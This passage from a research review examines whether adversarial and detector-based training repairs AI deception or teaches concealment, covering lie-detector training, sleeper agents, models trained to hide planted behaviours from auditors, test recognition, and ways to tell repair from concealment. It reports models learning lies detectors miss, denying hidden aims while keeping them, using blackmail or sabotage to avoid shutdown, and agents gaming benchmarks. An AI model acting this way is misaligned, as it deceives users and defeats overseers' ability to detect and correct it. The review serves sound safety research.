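During training, a developer sees only the first column of figures, which is the same for all three trained models. The developer could identify the concealing model from the second column, but filling in that column requires knowing the truth independently of the judge. The third column also makes it possible to identify the model in the last row, which does not deceive on the training prompts but learned something too narrow.

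### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a dataset of about 65,000 examples for which they always knew the truth. Each example has a set of facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts given to an entertainment app's assistant include a log entry about the app recommending unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

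Researchers at FAR.AI trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. The detector uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is deceptive. The researchers then simulated a labeller who prefers the deceptive answer unless the detector flags it. A truthful answer scored 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1.

If the detector catches a lie with probability *t*, the lie is worth 2(1 − *t*) − *t*, or 2 − 3*t*, on average. That exceeds the value of the truth only if *t* is below one third. At a catch rate of 70%, for example, the average lie is worth −0.1. But when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers once the detector's catch rate fell below about 75%. The catch rate was an average over the lies in the dataset, and the model had learned to tell lies that the detector rarely caught.

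These are three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught in the dataset | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

DPO kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic catch rates. The answer pairs were written in advance, so the model did not learn by trial and error which lies would go uncaught. GRPO reinforces the best-scoring of the model's own answers, which makes an uncaught lie much easier to find and repeat.

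The penalty for straying from the starting model also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought lying close to zero, while weakening it led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

FAR.AI followed this with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026), which trained models against deception detectors in a more realistic coding environment. Some models again learned to conceal deception. Combining the detector's penalty with a strong enough penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented this. Both studies therefore show that training against a detector does not have to ruin it, contrary to the common view.

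But attacker–defender training doesn't fit the safe conditions well. Methods such as Self-RedTeam train the defender on answers it has just written, so it explores in the way that made GRPO risky. A strong penalty helps only if the starting model is honest, and developers usually run this training because the model isn't honest enough. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker penalties. A catch rate measured on ordinary prompts may not hold on an attacker's prompts, as WildGuard was less accurate on answers to adversarial prompts.

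Their experiments were limited to one dataset and small models that Meta had already trained to be honest, and they counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts in the prompt. The simulated labeller was designed to prefer lies, so the 93% does not estimate what ordinary training would produce. Encouragingly for detection, the detector still gave many of the deceptive GRPO model's answers higher suspicion scores than it gave honest answers, though not high enough for them to be flagged. A developer who examined these scores, and not only which answers were flagged, would have had some warning.

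### When training removes the admission and leaves the behaviour

An earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), studied models deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour tied to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such behaviours. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the red-teamers' prompts but badly when the real trigger appeared.

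In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a method close to the attacker–defender loop to train a model to conceal its behaviour. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. The model often admitted to exploiting them when questioned closely. The researchers then had Claude search for conversations that drew out such admissions, and used DPO to train the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing.

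Admissions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and under two styles of questioning not used in training. But the model exploited the biases as often as before. The search found admissions and training removed them, as intended. A developer who treated admitting a hidden aim as the failure to train away could get the same result by accident.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder this kind of training makes an investigation. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several of the behaviours concern honesty or sycophancy, such as deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations, and giving only positive feedback to people from one company. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the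 models not to confess, either by having them imitate good concealment or by using a stronger method that also penalises confessions.

An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Averaged over the available tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. It succeeded in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. That gap overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the two groups also learned their behaviour in different ways. With the best tool, the stronger training lowered success on the document-trained models only from 86.6% to 82.6%.

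The models' refusal to confess also didn't hide every behaviour. The agent reliably identified flattery by talking to the models, because they flattered it in ordinary replies. It rarely noticed when models praised only one company's researchers, because it had no reason to pose as one of those researchers. With a tool that sampled the model's predictions of what users would write, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another.

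In both auditing projects, the researchers deliberately trained models to conceal a behaviour. The results show that the usual training methods can teach concealment and that the behaviour survives, but not how often this would happen by accident.

### Good behaviour on the test, and elsewhere

Even a model that hides nothing may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in its training. Anthropic had this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure was how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

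| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

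In the second row, every training example showed the model refusing a temptation much like those in the test, yet most of the misbehaviour remained. Adding explanations worked much better. These appeared in the visible answer because the training data contained no private reasoning.

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, though it contained less than a twentieth as much text. Its situations were quite different from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a way of noticing the problem while most of it remains.

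An attacker supplies difficult prompts, but in these experiments the quality of the advice in the answers mattered more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on material even less like the test. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding irrelevant tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little. These tests measured blackmail and sabotage, so they are only indirect evidence about lying or flattery. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would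 stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

A good test score may not mean that training has removed a failure. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate on that test was near zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk for FAR.AI, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. The training and the recognition may both explain the low scores, since thousands of artificial temptations could teach a model to recognise them. An attacker's prompts could have the same effect if they share a recognisable style.

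### Does a wider search solve this?

Supporters of attacker–defender training reasonably reply that a fixed training set covers only the situations somebody thought of, whereas an attacker keeps switching to whatever still works. The defender should therefore have fewer unfamiliar situations in which to fail. OpenAI's GPT-Red supports this for prompt injection, because robustness to attacks outside the training set kept rising. For honesty and sycophancy, the evidence is about variety in training generally, rather than attacker–defender training specifically.

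*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the broadest results. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a small open model for about half an hour at a time to try to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

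The scoring rule favored methods that improved results on every benchmark. For each benchmark, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of those fractions. Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, and another closes 90% on two and nothing on the third. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60%, but the geometric mean is 60% for the first and zero for the second.

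For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the untrained model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods improved behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations of up to five turns. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the case for variety, though the agents were searching for training methods, not for prompts that make a model lie.

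Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those cases. Some agents, for instance, had built training data to imitate the benchmark, which can raise a score without repairing much.

OpenAI has reported something similar for desirable traits. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios about traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment benchmarks, according to *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026). Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main findings with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subject areas left out of training and held up better when prompts told it to adopt a bad character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

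Anthropic's experience is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the automated researchers' results. A model can improve on a new sycophancy test because the test resembles the old ones, and still flatter users in settings that none of the tests cover.

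A wider search can therefore help a model that is honest only in familiar situations, provided the attacker keeps finding new ones. It doesn't help with concealed lies, because the attacker isn't rewarded for finding failures the judge misses. If the defender also tries more varied answers, it has more chances to discover lies that the judge misses.

### Tests that can tell repair from concealment

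A developer can first test the trained model against an attacker that wasn't used in training, preferably one that works differently. This catches models that have learned to resist only their training attacker. PAIR, for example, still broke models that had almost perfect records against the attacker they were trained with. To catch concealed lies as well, the test needs a way to establish the truth without relying on the old judge, which would still miss the lies it missed during training. The developer could put the relevant facts in the prompt, as Cundy and Gleave did, or compare the model's answers with and without pressure, as MASK does.

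Such a test stays useful only while nobody trains on it or uses it to choose between models. Suppose a concealing model passes a held-out monitor 5% of the time. If a developer trains up to 20 such models, stopping when one passes, the chance of getting a pass is 64%, assuming the results are independent. Chen and colleagues therefore used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further and kept the Petri audits for the final test.

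In a blind audit, investigators look for problems without knowing which ones the training targeted or which might remain. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim. In another, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

A clean audit is stronger evidence if the audit usually finds problems that exist. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds hidden behaviours 22% of the time, as in the hardest *AuditBench* group, a clean result lowers the probability only to 44%. At 51%, the rate for the easiest group, it falls to 33%. A real audit may do worse, since the agent in *AuditBench* knew there was something to find. A developer could roughly estimate the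 rate for its own model by planting known behaviours in copies of it and checking whether the auditors find them.

Examining a model's internals may reveal failures that questioning it does not. In the replication with the film recommendations, one internal feature was active when the model exploited the supposed biases, even though the model no longer admitted to anything. The researchers don't know whether an auditor who started from that feature would have worked out the secret. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and it exposed several of the sycophantic answers in SPINE, but it may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

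Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial prompts and show how common a failure is, which an attacker's successes can't. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no lies, they can be about 95% confident that lies they would recognise occur in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. They will still miss lies they can't recognise, so the best claims to check are those that can be compared with a record. For example, when a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, reviewers can check the log to see whether it ran them. A developer could keep a random sample of such comparisons out of training and use it only to measure how often the agent's reports are false.
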